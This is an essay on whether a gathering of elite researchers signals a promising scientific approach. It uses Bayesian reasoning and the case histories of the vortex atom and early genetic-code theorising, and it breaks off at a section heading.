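# When elite technical talent gathered around approaches that did not deliver

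## Why able researchers might be taken as a sign of promise

Scientists and engineers of recognised ability have several times gathered around an approach that later failed to reach the goals its proponents had set. In the last third of the nineteenth century, some of Britain's best mathematical physicists tried to explain atoms as vortex rings in a fluid that filled all space. In the 1980s, companies and governments put large sums and many good computer scientists into expert systems, programs that perform a narrow task using hand-written rules taken from human specialists. An approach here means a shared way of attacking a problem, with its own methods and goals, that several researchers pursue. A concentration of talent exists when many researchers of recognised high ability work on one approach at the same time.

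Students choosing a supervisor, officials dividing a research budget and investors looking for the next industry often cannot judge an approach on its technical merits, so they look at who is working on it. They reason that able people choose their problems well, so a field that attracts them is probably promising. Dixon (2013), in *What the smartest people do on the weekend*, gave a blunt version of this argument. He wrote that business people vote with their dollars and mostly want near-term returns, while engineers "vote with their time" and mostly want to invent interesting things. He pointed to the personal computer, the web and most open source software, all of which began with hobbyists. By 2017, when he discussed the idea in *The Future of Tech, with Chris Dixon* (Dixon and O’Shaughnessy, 2017), he was a partner at a large venture capital firm and used it as a rule of thumb for spotting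 trends.

### Judgement and commitment

The best-known defence of scientists' judgement comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared free scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle together, each watching what the others have just fitted and taking the next step he is best equipped to take. Polanyi argued that a scientist wants the most from his limited powers, so he picks a problem neither too hard nor too easy for him. As an example of collective judgement, Polanyi described the response to experiments Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, purporting to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire pass surprisingly large energies to it. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe them or bother to repeat them, and in his opinion they missed nothing. He conceded that scientific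 opinion is sometimes mistaken and may suppress original work for a time.

The mathematician Richard Hamming similarly observed in *You and Your Research* that, to his knowledge, nobody worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity during his thirty years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, because nobody had a way to attack them. Both anecdotes are about researchers rejecting poor prospects. Ranking the remaining prospects is harder, and there are some measurements of it.

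In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) drew 405 prediction tasks from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and asked specialists to forecast the results. The forecasts were correct about 20% of the time. The specialists also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. So they could judge fairly well which of their own forecasts to trust. But the tasks were single experiments, and a careful specialist would probably rate the outcome of a ten-year programme as hard to predict.

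Researchers did worse on a test closer to the choice of approach. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed language-processing researchers pairs of ideas aimed at the same goal and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Even a composite of the best performer on each topic, picked after the fact, reached only 60%. The pairs were a deliberately difficult subset, and 45 are too few to rule out modest skill. Still, a language model that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs scored 64.4% on the same items, so the descriptions contained usable clues. Individual specialists agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared professional sense of what works, because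 five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.

Able researchers can also be taken as a sign of promise because of what they give up to pursue an approach. Someone who spends ten years on it forgoes whatever else those years might have produced, which is stronger evidence of belief than a stated opinion. Changing direction is also hard. The Harvard economist Kyle Myers found that it takes a lot of funding to draw scientists towards new topics, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). This difficulty makes joining a field from elsewhere a stronger sign of promise, but it makes staying in one a weaker sign, because a person who has lost faith in an approach may still find it too hard to leave.

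### Other reasons for joining

Many researchers never make the deliberate choice that the inference requires. In 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), a former physicist who now interviews scientists as a journalist recalls asking them why they study what they do. Surprisingly often, they studied a topic because it was available, for example because a professor in that area taught the introductory course or an adviser had contacts at a certain laboratory. The more romantic accounts tended to involve the same career steps. These are one writer's impressions, drawn from people who went on to secure permanent posts. Uri Alon's *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009) adds that scientists seldom discuss problem choice openly, and that this can lead people to choose whatever will yield publications, a job and tenure.

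Hiring then carries topics from one department to another. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, traced five research topics through the 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science. Departments took up one of these topics 241 times, and in 88 of those cases (37%) the topic arrived with a new hire who had already worked on it. Some of this would happen by chance. When they shuffled paper titles among researchers, hiring still appeared to account for 20% to 34% of adoptions, depending on the topic, and for deep learning the real figure was barely higher than the shuffled one. In their simulations of ideas spreading along the hiring network, an idea that started at a prestigious university travelled further than an equally good idea from a less prestigious one. An observer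 who counts the distinguished departments working on a topic may therefore be counting places that hired former students of the same few departments.

Talent also follows prizes. In *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) compared topics associated with a prizewinner with topics in the same discipline that had grown in step with them for the previous ten years. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had gained 47% more star scientists (the most-cited 5% of a discipline) and 37% more newcomers than their matches. In the subset of topics where the team could check funding, differences in it did not explain the gap. Jin and colleagues claim only a statistical association. A prize committee may know something about a topic's merits, but an observer could then learn this from the prize itself, and the stars who came afterwards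 would add little further evidence.

A topic's funding is hard to separate from its popularity. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, sorted more than 58 million documents into 91,726 topics and found that a topic's prominence, a measure of its visibility and momentum, explained over a third of the variance in its funding. Prominent topics also received far more money per researcher. An ambitious researcher therefore has reason to move to a prominent topic whatever its long-run prospects. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) finds that rigid loyalty to an older niche could reduce researchers' influence in the years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the rise of deep learning. The fashionable move was also sound in that case, so a choice made for career reasons can still be right, but it is weaker evidence of a topic's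 promise.

Researchers may also be drawn to an approach because they enjoy the work. Polanyi thought that a scientist should follow the line of greatest excitement, since excitement marks a problem suited to his powers. But a problem can suit a mathematician superbly and still belong to an approach that is wrong about the world. Wen and colleagues found that their specialists were often misled when the more mathematically complex of two ideas was the one that failed. *A Case Study of a Scientific Blunder. History and Philosophical Teachings* (2020) describes X, a theorist who did mistaken work on high-temperature superconductivity after 1986. X hoped for recognition and perhaps promotion, enjoyed the intensity of a subject that the whole world was watching, and admired Phil Anderson, a leading theorist who had praised his doctoral work.

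Researchers' motives for entering a field seem to change as it grows. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) draws on a survey of 720 researchers in neural networks, which are brain-inspired computing systems that learn from data. Academics who had entered before the field was respectable gave more weight to its intellectual appeal. Later entrants gave more weight to the opinions of leading researchers, the successes of others, recognition and funding. If that pattern is general, early entrants provide more independent evidence of a field's promise than later ones, some of whom may be copying earlier choices and disregarding their own evidence (an information cascade). However, the respondents were recalling decisions sometimes made many years earlier, and the survey went out in 1990, after the field's revival, so it missed pioneers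 who had given up. A literature review, *Research topic choice* (2025), also notes a discrepancy between the motives scientists report and the behaviour others observe.

Observers can also misjudge who is able. In *Misidentifying talent*, Luu recounts how baseball scouts passed over players such as Joe Morgan because they were short, even though the sport has excellent statistics. When he asked engineers at large technology companies whom they rated highly, some judged colleagues by their output, others by height and confidence, and others by schools and former employers. Research output is harder to measure than baseball performance. An observer who identifies talent by famous institutions is measuring prestige, which is also one of the things that draws people to a field.

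### Succeeding at a problem and choosing one

The statement that talent matters can mean that able people make a given approach more likely to succeed, or that their presence shows which approach is good. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, and that agreement makes the second seem more plausible than it should.

In a 1968 review of James Watson's *The Double Helix*, the biologist Peter Medawar distinguished between how clever people are and what they work on. idiolect's *Something to be clever about* (2004) quotes the review by way of Richard Dawkins. Medawar wrote that the English departments of Oxford and Cambridge produced more than twenty graduates as clever as Watson in the 1950s, but that Watson had the advantage of "something important to be clever about". He supposed that Watson would have ended up in literary studies if he had been born in Britain, which makes the choice of subject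 largely an accident of schooling.

It is unsettled whether good judgement on one question carries over to others. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* discusses the usual counter-examples, Isaac Newton's alchemy and Linus Pauling's faith in huge doses of vitamin C, but warns that people remember them because they are striking. The essay also describes the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which a small group of people, not necessarily highly educated or expert in the subject, consistently beat the other participants at forecasting international affairs. So skill at forecasting exists, but it may not be the skill that earns someone a reputation for brilliance.

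### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the matter in numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds, as in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio here is how much more often talent gathers around productive approaches than around unproductive ones. Concentrated talent is like a positive test result in the medical example from Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, where the result's value as evidence depends on how often people without the disease also test positive.

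In a hypothetical set of 100 approaches, 20 are productive. Talented researchers gather around 60% of the productive approaches and 30% of the unproductive ones.

| | Talent gathers | Talent stays away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Unproductive | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. The odds before looking at talent are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 1 to 2, a probability of one third, which matches the 12 productive approaches among the 36 with talent in the table. An observer who sees the best people in the field joining an approach should raise their estimate that it will be productive from 20% to 33%, and still expect it to fail. The ratio would have to be 4 to reach even odds.

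A ratio above 1 does not prove that able people choose well. Suppose instead that they pick half of all approaches at random, and that their work raises the success rate from 15% to 25%. The overall rate is again 20%. Able people then work on 62.5% of the successes and about 47% of the failures, a ratio of 1.3, even though they chose at random. The source of the ratio hardly matters to an investor who only wants to predict success, but it matters a great deal to an official deciding where to send the next able person.

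### What counts as unproductive

Under a strict standard, an approach is unproductive if it fails to reach the goals its proponents set, even if it yields other results. A looser standard would make every approach a success, because able people rarely work for ten years and produce nothing. The goals have to come from what the proponents wrote while they were seeking colleagues and money, since later accounts tend to narrow the aim to fit the result.

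A by-product is a useful result that nobody had set as a goal. It may be worth more than the goal would have been, but the goal is still unmet. Opportunity cost, meaning what the same people would have achieved elsewhere, is a separate and much more speculative matter because it concerns events that did not happen. Some cases are still undecided. String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, is a contested example. Its goal of a unified physics has no deadline, and physicists disagree about whether the lack of a decisive test counts against it.

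An unproductive approach may still have been a reasonable choice. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex essay gives the example of Aristotle, who proposed a southern continent on weak grounds. In 1814, after generations of voyages had found open sea, the navigator Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea as having "no probability". Flinders was wrong but arguably had better reasons than Aristotle, although other commenters thought him overconfident about a large unexplored area. This is hard to see in hindsight, because once the outcome is known, the evidence for it looks obvious and the people who missed it look careless.

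### Selection bias and the choice of cases

Selection bias is the error of drawing a general rule from cases chosen because of how they ended. Another commenter on the same essay describes a swindle that relies on it. The swindler tells 500 people that a stock will rise and another 500 that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct forecast, and repeats this until a handful of people believe he is never wrong. Dixon's list of hobbies has a similar weakness, because it includes only those that became industries.

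A catalogue of talented researchers' failures misleads in the opposite direction. In the invented world above, a historian could write a book about the 24 unproductive approaches that attracted talent, and readers would conclude that talent is a bad sign, even though it doubles the odds of success in that world. Estimating the ratio requires all four groups in the table, including the approaches that worked without attracting the best people.

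A usable case therefore needs records of the talent involved, a goal that the proponents stated, and an outcome that later readers can trace, whether the approach succeeded or failed. The vortex atom and expert systems meet these conditions. So do the Manhattan Project, which reached its goal, and neural networks, which many able researchers avoided for years before the approach succeeded. The conditions still favour large, conspicuous efforts, because an approach that a few gifted people tried for a year and quietly dropped leaves almost no trace. Without a count of such attempts, no set of histories can supply real values for the invented 60% and 30%.

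## The vortex atom in British physics, 1867–1898

Chemists and physicists who used atoms in their theories in the 1860s could say very little about what an atom was. The kinetic theory of gases, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, treated molecules as small, hard, elastic balls. This worked fairly well for gases, but it did not explain why each chemical element emits its own set of colours when heated. In 1867 William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist later known as Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were rings of whirling motion in a fluid that filled all space. In *The Vortex Atom*, Kragh (2002) estimates that about 25 scientists, almost all in Britain, contributed to the theory or argued for it.

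### Permanent rings

The mathematics came from the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1858 published a study of rotation in a perfect fluid, meaning one with no friction and a constant density. In his sense, fluid rotates at a point if a tiny ball of it, suddenly turned solid, would be spinning. A vortex line follows the axis of this spin from point to point, and a vortex filament is a thin tube of such lines. Falconer (2019), in *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, sets out his results. Fluid that is not rotating never starts, and rotating fluid never stops, so a filament always consists of the same portion of fluid wherever it drifts. A filament also has a strength, which is the same all along its length and never changes:

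strength = cross-sectional area × rate of spin

A filament that stretches and becomes thinner must therefore spin faster. Helmholtz also concluded that a filament must either end at a boundary of the fluid or close on itself, so in a fluid without boundaries every filament forms a ring. His argument for this last step falls short of the standards of modern topology, but his readers accepted it.

Helmholtz was interested in real fluids and never suggested that his rings were atoms. Kelvin had read the paper by 1859 but did not make the connection until January 1867, when his friend Peter Guthrie Tait, a professor at Edinburgh, gave him a demonstration. Silver, in *Scottish Physics and Knot Theory’s Odd Origins*, describes the apparatus as a wooden box with a hole at one end and a towel stretched over the other, filled with fumes from ammonia, salt and sulphuric acid. When Tait struck the towel,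 a smoke ring flew out of the hole. If two rings travelled in line, the front one widened and slowed while the rear one shrank, sped up and passed through it, and then they exchanged places again. Rings that approached at an angle glanced off each other and shook violently. Silliman (1963), in *William Thomson*, reports that even a knife could not cut a ring, which moved aside or wriggled around the blade.

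Kelvin wrote to Helmholtz within days, and on 18 February he presented the theory to the Royal Society of Edinburgh. In that paper, *On Vortex Atoms*, he attacked the "monstrous assumption of infinitely strong and infinitely rigid pieces of matter". He complained that believers in hard atoms explained the elasticity of a gas by declaring its atoms elastic, which explained nothing. A vortex ring was permanent by Helmholtz's theorem, and the smoke rings suggested that it would rebound from its neighbours without any special force.

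The rings could also explain spectra, the patterns of coloured lines that glowing elements emit. A disturbed smoke ring quivers at definite rates, and Kelvin supposed that a vortex atom would do the same and so emit light of definite colours. Sodium emits two yellow lines very close together, and Kelvin thought a sodium atom probably consisted of two nearly equal rings, linked like a chain. He used knots to account for the variety of elements. A filament might be knotted before its ends joined, and since filaments in a perfect fluid cannot cut through one another, the knot could never come undone. Each element could then be a different knot or set of links, and Kelvin showed his audience wire models of several.

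Thomson had been thinking about vortex atoms for only a month. He had not calculated what happens when two rings collide obliquely, or how a knotted ring vibrates, and he relied on observations of smoke rings for both. Tait later noticed a problem with the idea. A simple ring has few modes of vibration that could produce visible light, so an atom with a rich spectrum must be a complicated knot. In 1877 he asked what had become of all the simpler knots.

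### Kelvin's followers

The theory attracted few researchers at first. In 1873 James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations describe electricity and magnetism, complained in a review that Kelvin seemed to have the field to himself. Kragh suggests that others may have stayed away because Kelvin's prestige made them see the subject as his. By 1880 that prestige was drawing people in, and more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists, mostly trained at Cambridge, took up vortex motion. They included William Hicks, J. J. Thomson (no relation of Kelvin's), Augustus Love, Micaiah Hill, Horace Lamb, Alfred Greenhill and Alfred Basset.

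They were able people. Tait had come first in Cambridge's final examination in mathematics and Kelvin second, and J. J. Thomson would later discover the electron. The subject also suited a young mathematician's career, because it offered a supply of hard, publishable problems and had the country's most famous physicist as its patron. Cambridge set the action of two vortices on each other as the topic of its Adams Prize for 1882, and J. J. Thomson, then in his mid-twenties, won it with *A Treatise on the Motion of Vortex Rings*. Kelvin refereed a related paper of his for the Royal Society. Hicks became a professor in Sheffield in 1883, and by 1885 Hill had a chair at University College London. Their vortex work plainly did not hold them back, though it may not have won them these posts.

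Maxwell made the best intellectual case for working on the theory. In an article on atoms for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1875, he wrote that other theorists could invent a new force whenever a new phenomenon required one. Kelvin could not, because his fluid had only inertia, constant density and perfect mobility, so once a ring was moving, the laws of fluid motion fixed everything about it. Maxwell admitted that the mathematical difficulties were enormous, "but the glory of surmounting them would be unique". To someone with a Cambridge training, that difficulty was part of the attraction. Falconer argues that the theory let the Cambridge-trained elite use its mathematics and assert its authority over physicists who had less mathematics.

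Many of the group also had religious reasons for supporting the theory. Since no natural process could make or destroy a vortex in a perfect fluid, Kelvin and Tait concluded that a creator must have made the atoms. The theory's admirers ignored the mathematician William Clifford, who argued from the same fact that it was much less economical than they supposed, because if each element was a different kind of ring, the creator had to set at least 63 kinds in motion.

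Many of the mathematicians made little connection between their work and real atoms. In an 1894 paper on two rings moving in the same direction, Love remarked only that such motion might conceivably matter for radiation and chemical combination before turning to the mathematics. Others in this tradition rarely mentioned any measurable property of matter. Their papers show that they found the equations interesting, but give little evidence of whether they expected atoms to be vortices.

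Few people outside Britain and the United States adopted the theory. Helmholtz, who understood the mathematics as well as anybody, did not mention it in his 1881 lecture on chemical atoms, where it would have fitted well. Gustav Kirchhoff, another leading German physicist, said privately that he liked the theory and wished it could explain gravitation, but he left it out of his published lectures on vortex motion. These omissions do not show that either man rejected it. Still, most of the theory's able supporters in 1885 had learned the same mathematics at the same university and admired the same man, so they were hardly independent judges.

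### Gravity, heat and sound

Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists must reject the vortex atom at once if it could not explain gravitation. Hicks made the most serious attempt to explain gravitation with vortices. Between 1879 and 1883 he showed that hollow vortices pulsating in the fluid could attract each other with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, as gravity does. His force law also implied a second kind of matter that would repel the ordinary kind. Kelvin tried to revive Georges-Louis Le Sage's eighteenth-century theory, in which tiny particles fly through space in all directions and push two bodies together because each body shields the other. Kelvin replaced the particles with small vortices. Maxwell doubted that anything could stay cool under such a bombardment. By 1881 Kelvin himself saw no way to explain why gravity seems to pull equally on crystals however they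 lie, when many crystals have different properties in different directions.

Heat was a worse problem, because the trouble came from the very feature that had made the rings attractive. In the kinetic theory of the time, energy spreads equally over all the independent ways in which a molecule can move. If there are n of them, the ratio between a gas's two specific heats (the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure and at constant volume) is

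ratio = (n + 2) / n

With n = 6 the ratio is 1.33, but experiments on diatomic gases gave about 1.41, so the hard-ball theory was already in difficulty. A vortex ring can vibrate in infinitely many ways, which was supposed to explain spectra but makes n infinite and the ratio 1. Maxwell pointed out in 1877 that such atoms would soon turn all their energy of motion into internal vibration, and that the gas would have an infinite specific heat. J. J. Thomson replied that energy does not spread equally. He was right that it does not always do so, but the reason turned out to be quantum theory, not vortices.

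He also worked out a vortex theory of gases that experiment could distinguish from the ordinary one. A vortex ring that gains energy grows wider and moves more slowly, so in his gas the atoms slow down as the temperature rises. He suggested that measurements of hot gas escaping through a small hole might decide between the two theories, but apparently nobody made them. Osborne Reynolds, an engineer and physicist in Manchester, found a test that needed no new experiment. He argued in 1883 that sound cannot travel faster than the atoms that carry it, so in a vortex gas it should slow down as the gas gets hotter. Because the speed of sound in real gases rises with the square root of the temperature, Reynolds decided against the vortex atom.

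J. J. Thomson had more success with chemistry. He calculated that up to six vortices can circulate stably at equal distances around a ring, but seven cannot, and inferred that in a gas no atom could hold more than six others. This agreed with the known compounds, of which only tungsten chloride reached six. He explained an atom's valency, the number of partners it can take, by the number of rings linked together in it. But his scheme gave nitrogen and phosphorus a valency of one, which chemists knew to be wrong, and he needed some arbitrary assumptions to make other elements fit. The agreement on the limit of six was real, but it was little support for a theory meant to yield all the properties of matter.

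### A theory that could fit anything

George Francis FitzGerald, a Dublin physicist sympathetic to vortex theories, discussed their difficulties in an 1896 lecture to the London Chemical Society, which Kragh describes in detail. Mercury atoms weigh about 200 times as much as hydrogen atoms, and FitzGerald found that a mercury ring would therefore need a radius 14 times as great. He did not explain the figure, but it is close to the square root of 200, which follows if all rings have the same strength and a ring's momentum grows with the square of its radius. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, a mercury atom would take up about 2,800 times as much space as a hydrogen atom, but experiments showed no such difference.

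FitzGerald replied that heavy atoms might have thick, slowly rotating cores, which would give them more momentum for the same strength. He also suggested that they might be spherical or worm-like vortices instead of rings. Some of these move faster when they gain energy, so they would also avoid Reynolds's objection about sound.

A vortex ring becomes harder to accelerate as it gains energy, so in the vortex theory a hot body should have more inertia than a cold one. If its weight did not increase in proportion, astronomers' calculations of the planets' motions would be seriously wrong. FitzGerald observed that nobody had reliably measured how weight varies with temperature, so it might increase by exactly the right amount. This was possible, but the only reason to believe it was that the theory would otherwise conflict with astronomy.

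Hicks had been changing the vortex in this way since the early 1880s. Physicists thought that the ether, the medium that carried light, was extremely thin, so it was hard to see how atoms made of ether could form such dense matter. Hicks decided that the core of a vortex must be denser than the fluid around it. He also studied rings with empty cores, which can vibrate in so many ways that they could reproduce almost any spectrum. Kelvin welcomed the hollow rings as a possible new start. Hicks conceded that the theory lost some of its simplicity by using two elementary substances instead of one. It also lost much of what Maxwell had praised, because Kelvin had done without adjustable forces and theorists could now adjust the density of the core instead.

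By the 1890s the vortex theorists could choose from rings, columns, spheres and spirals, with solid or hollow cores. They also had the vortex sponge, a fluid packed with tiny vortices that was mainly a model of the ether. FitzGerald had said in 1888 that with so many possible motions, it seemed almost impossible that the explanation of the universe would not be found among them. Kragh criticizes this flexibility, using chlorine as an example. The theory could in principle account for chlorine's measured atomic weight, but it could have accounted for any other weight equally well.

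### Exhaustion

Every version of the theory required its vortex rings to keep their shape when disturbed, but Helmholtz had proved only the weaker result that a vortex lasts. After ten years of work, Kelvin had proved stability only for a single straight column. He had a general argument that fluid motion is stable when its energy is at a maximum or a minimum, but the energy of a vortex ring is at a saddle point, which is a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others. The argument therefore could not settle whether rings are stable. Around 1887 he came to believe that the ring was unstable and would gradually dissipate, but he never published a proof.

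The leading figures stopped working on the theory one by one. Tait told Kelvin in December 1883 that he was going to "smash" vortex atoms at a meeting in Edinburgh, and he stopped referring to them soon afterwards. J. J. Thomson did not mention them in his 1888 book on the physics of chemical reactions. Hicks continued the longest and was still proposing spiral vortices in 1898. That year the American physicist Silas Holman published replies from Kelvin and J. J. Thomson to his questions about the theory. Kelvin wrote that he had given it up "with great regret" because it had not helped him with crystals, electricity, chemistry or gravitation. J. J. Thomson, who had not worked on it for years, wrote that he knew of nothing the theory clearly could not explain, and that he still regarded a vortex explanation as the goal.

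Historians disagree about why physicists gave up the theory. Silliman writes that the cause was J. J. Thomson's work of 1897, which showed that atoms contain smaller particles. Kragh thinks the theory was nearly dead a decade earlier through "abandonment by exhaustion", because no experiment had refuted it but it made so little progress that people lost interest. The dates support Kragh's view, since Kelvin, Tait and J. J. Thomson had all turned to other things by about 1890. The electron then gave physicists a better way to think about the inside of the atom, which helps to explain why so few returned to the vortex theory.

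News of this spread slowly. Holman still ranked the vortex atom above its rivals in 1898. Albert Michelson, the American physicist famous for his measurements of light, wrote in a 1903 book that it "ought to be true even if it is not". In 1904 the American chemist Francis Venable praised it as the apparent culmination of centuries of work. By then the people who understood the theory best had been leaving it for more than fifteen years, but researchers rarely publish a decision to stop working on something. An outsider who judged the theory by the eminent physicists associated with it would have been badly out of date.

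Kragh compares the episode with modern string theory. In both cases, he writes, physicists expected mathematics to lead them to a final theory and found it very hard to connect their theories with experiment. The vortex theorists could not calculate the properties of a hydrogen atom, and when he was writing, in 2002, string theorists could not calculate those of an electron or a proton. He quotes a hopeful remark that the string theorist Edward Witten made in 1998 and observes that Hicks or FitzGerald might have said much the same about vortices. But he warns against overstating the similarity. The vortex atom used only established mechanics and introduced no new physical principle. He also considered the string theory of his day remarkably inflexible, whereas the vortex theorists could always try another shape. The comparison is mostly about how physicists talk when they think a final theory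 is near, so the failure of the vortex atom is poor evidence about string theory.

### Knots, fluids and electrons

Tait told the British Association in 1871 that vortex atoms, if correct, would "enable us thoroughly to understand matter". The approach was unproductive by that standard, but its by-products were considerable.

Knot theory is the best known of them. In 1876 Tait set out to list every possible knot, believing, according to Silver, that he was building a table of the chemical elements. He sorted knots by their smallest number of crossings, the places where one strand passes over another in a flat drawing, and first got as far as seven. With help from a clergyman, Thomas Kirkman, and an American mathematician, Charles Little, he later reached ten. Kirkman then sent him a list of 1,581 knots with eleven crossings, and Tait decided that he could spare no more time. He could not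 prove that two knots were different and relied on his eye for shapes. In the 1920s mathematicians with better methods found his tables essentially correct, though they never matched the elements. Tait's later papers on knots do not mention vortex atoms. Researchers have since used knot theory to study DNA, fluids and the sun.

Research on the vortex atom also advanced the study of fluids. Kelvin showed that Helmholtz's theorems all follow from a single one: the sum of the fluid's speed along a closed loop that moves with the fluid never changes. He named this sum the circulation. Hill found the spherical vortex, and J. J. Thomson worked out how two vortex rings affect each other. Silliman writes that these men pursued a fantasy but helped to shape modern hydrodynamics and aerodynamics.

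It is harder to say how much of this was due to the vortex atom. Helmholtz had proved his theorems nine years before Kelvin's proposal, and other physicists were studying fluids for their own sake, so much of the hydrodynamics would probably have come anyway, if more slowly. The case for crediting the vortex atom with the knot tables is stronger. Carl Friedrich Gauss and his student Johann Listing had both looked at knots decades earlier without getting far, and it is hard to imagine anyone spending years on Tait's tedious lists without some belief that they described the real world.

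J. J. Thomson kept using his vortex methods after he moved on from the vortex atom. In his 1897 paper, now famous as the discovery of the electron, he asked how a large number of equal particles would arrange themselves inside an atom, the same question he had asked about vortices in his prize essay. For his 1904 atomic model, he adapted the essay's stability calculations, replacing vortices with electrons. That model was also wrong, but it was part of the work that led to the modern atom.

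## Theorists and the genetic code, 1954–1961

Mathematical appeal had helped to draw able people to the vortex atom, and in the 1950s it drew a smaller group to the genetic code. Proteins, which carry out most of the functions of a living cell, are long chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. Cells build nearly all proteins from the same twenty kinds of amino acid. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, the molecule of heredity, and suggested that the order of its bases carries the genetic information. DNA has only four kinds of base: adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine, or A, C, G and T. In RNA, a related molecule that cells use to make proteins, uracil (U) replaces T. The problem was how a sequence of four kinds of base could determine a sequence of twenty kinds of amino acid.

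One base per amino acid would allow only four amino acids, and two would allow 4 × 4 = 16, which is too few for the twenty found in proteins. Three bases give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, so anyone who favoured triplets had to explain why there are only twenty amino acids. Nobody could yet read the order of bases in DNA, and biochemists knew the amino acid sequences of only a few proteins, so for several years people worked on the problem mostly by reasoning.

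### Gamow's diamonds

George Gamow, a Russian-born theoretical physicist who had helped develop the Big Bang theory, made the first attempt. He had never worked in biology. In 1954 he published a model in which proteins form directly on DNA. Neighbouring bases in DNA are about as far apart as neighbouring amino acids in a protein. Gamow supposed that each kind of amino acid fits into a matching diamond-shaped hollow along the double helix.

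As Roth explains in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, each hollow has a base at each of its four corners. The left and right bases face each other across the helix, where A always pairs with T and G with C. The top and bottom bases can be any of the four. Gamow assumed that swapping left with right, or top with bottom, made no difference to the fit. This leaves two choices for the sides and ten for the top and bottom (four with equal bases and six with different ones), giving 2 × 10 = 20 combinations. Gamow had a list of 25 common amino acids and, according to Roth, simply kept the first 20. Watson and Crick thought his selection poor and drew up their own list, which also had 20 amino acids and is the one in today's textbooks.

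Neighbouring hollows share bases, so a single base helps determine more than one amino acid. Biologists call this an overlapping code, and it limits which amino acids can be neighbours. If each triplet shares two bases with the next, a pair of neighbouring amino acids depends on only four bases. This allows at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 different pairs, out of the 400 that twenty amino acids could otherwise form.

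Crick checked the diamond code against the first protein sequences, recently determined by the Cambridge biochemist Frederick Sanger. Two of the known fragments were serine–tyrosine–serine and leucine–tyrosine–leucine, and no way of assigning amino acids to hollows allows both. Insulins from different animals can also differ in a single amino acid, whereas changing one base in Gamow's code always changes at least two. Crick also had chemical objections, which Fry (2022) describes in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*. He saw nothing on the surface of DNA that could distinguish similar amino acids, and asked, "Where are the knobby hydrophobic surfaces to distinguish valine from leucine and isoleucine?" The hollows also had no direction, so the same stretch of DNA would produce a protein's sequence forwards and backwards equally often.

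Gamow moved on to other schemes. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* quotes a 1954 letter in which he told the biologist Martynas Yčas about a proposal from Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist. In Teller's code, two bases and the size of the preceding amino acid would determine the next amino acid. Gamow and Yčas then used hundreds of hours of computing time on MANIAC, a computer built for weapons research at Los Alamos, first trying to rescue overlapping codes and then testing non-overlapping ones.

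Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist who would soon join Crick in Cambridge, ruled out overlapping triplet codes in general. When successive triplets share two bases, only four different triplets can follow any given one. An amino acid with nine different right-hand neighbours, for example, must therefore have at least three triplets. Brenner went through the sequences then known, from 24 proteins by Roth's count, and found that the amino acids in them would need 70 triplets, more than the 64 that exist. Later evidence from mutations supported his conclusion, since a mutation typically alters one amino acid without changing its neighbours.

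### The RNA Tie Club

In 1954 Gamow, at Watson's suggestion, founded the RNA Tie Club to solve the problem. It was to have twenty members, one for each amino acid, and four honorary members, one for each base. Each would wear a tie embroidered with a helix. Members included Watson, Crick, Brenner, Teller, the physicists Richard Feynman and Max Delbrück, and the chemists Melvin Calvin and Erwin Chargaff.

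DevPath's *Cracking the Non-Ribosomal Code* gives the club eight Nobel laureates, while other accounts give it six. The higher figure probably includes two honorary members, Fritz Lipmann and Albert Szent-Györgyi, who had won the prize before the club began. Six of the twenty full members also won it: Calvin, Watson, Crick, Feynman, Delbrück and Brenner. All six won in 1961 or later, so an observer in 1955 could not have used those prizes to judge the club, although several of the members were already eminent.

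The club was also much less active than its membership list suggests. In Web of Stories' *George Gamow and the RNA Tie Club*, an interview from 1993, Crick recalled that it never met as a whole and that he did not know whether it ever reached twenty members. Gamow had enrolled his friends, some of whom had no particular connection with the subject. Small groups met now and then, and members circulated speculative notes that few other people would have wanted to read. According to Wellcome Collection records, forty copies were made of the most admired note. In his letter about Teller's scheme, Gamow mentioned that Teller was busy with the hydrogen bomb at the time.

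The surviving work came mostly from a handful of people, one of whom, the theoretical chemist John Griffith, was not among the Tie Club's twenty members. The club was therefore a weak example of concentrated talent. Several members did little more than join, so its membership does not show that twenty people independently favored solving the code by theory.

### Deriving twenty

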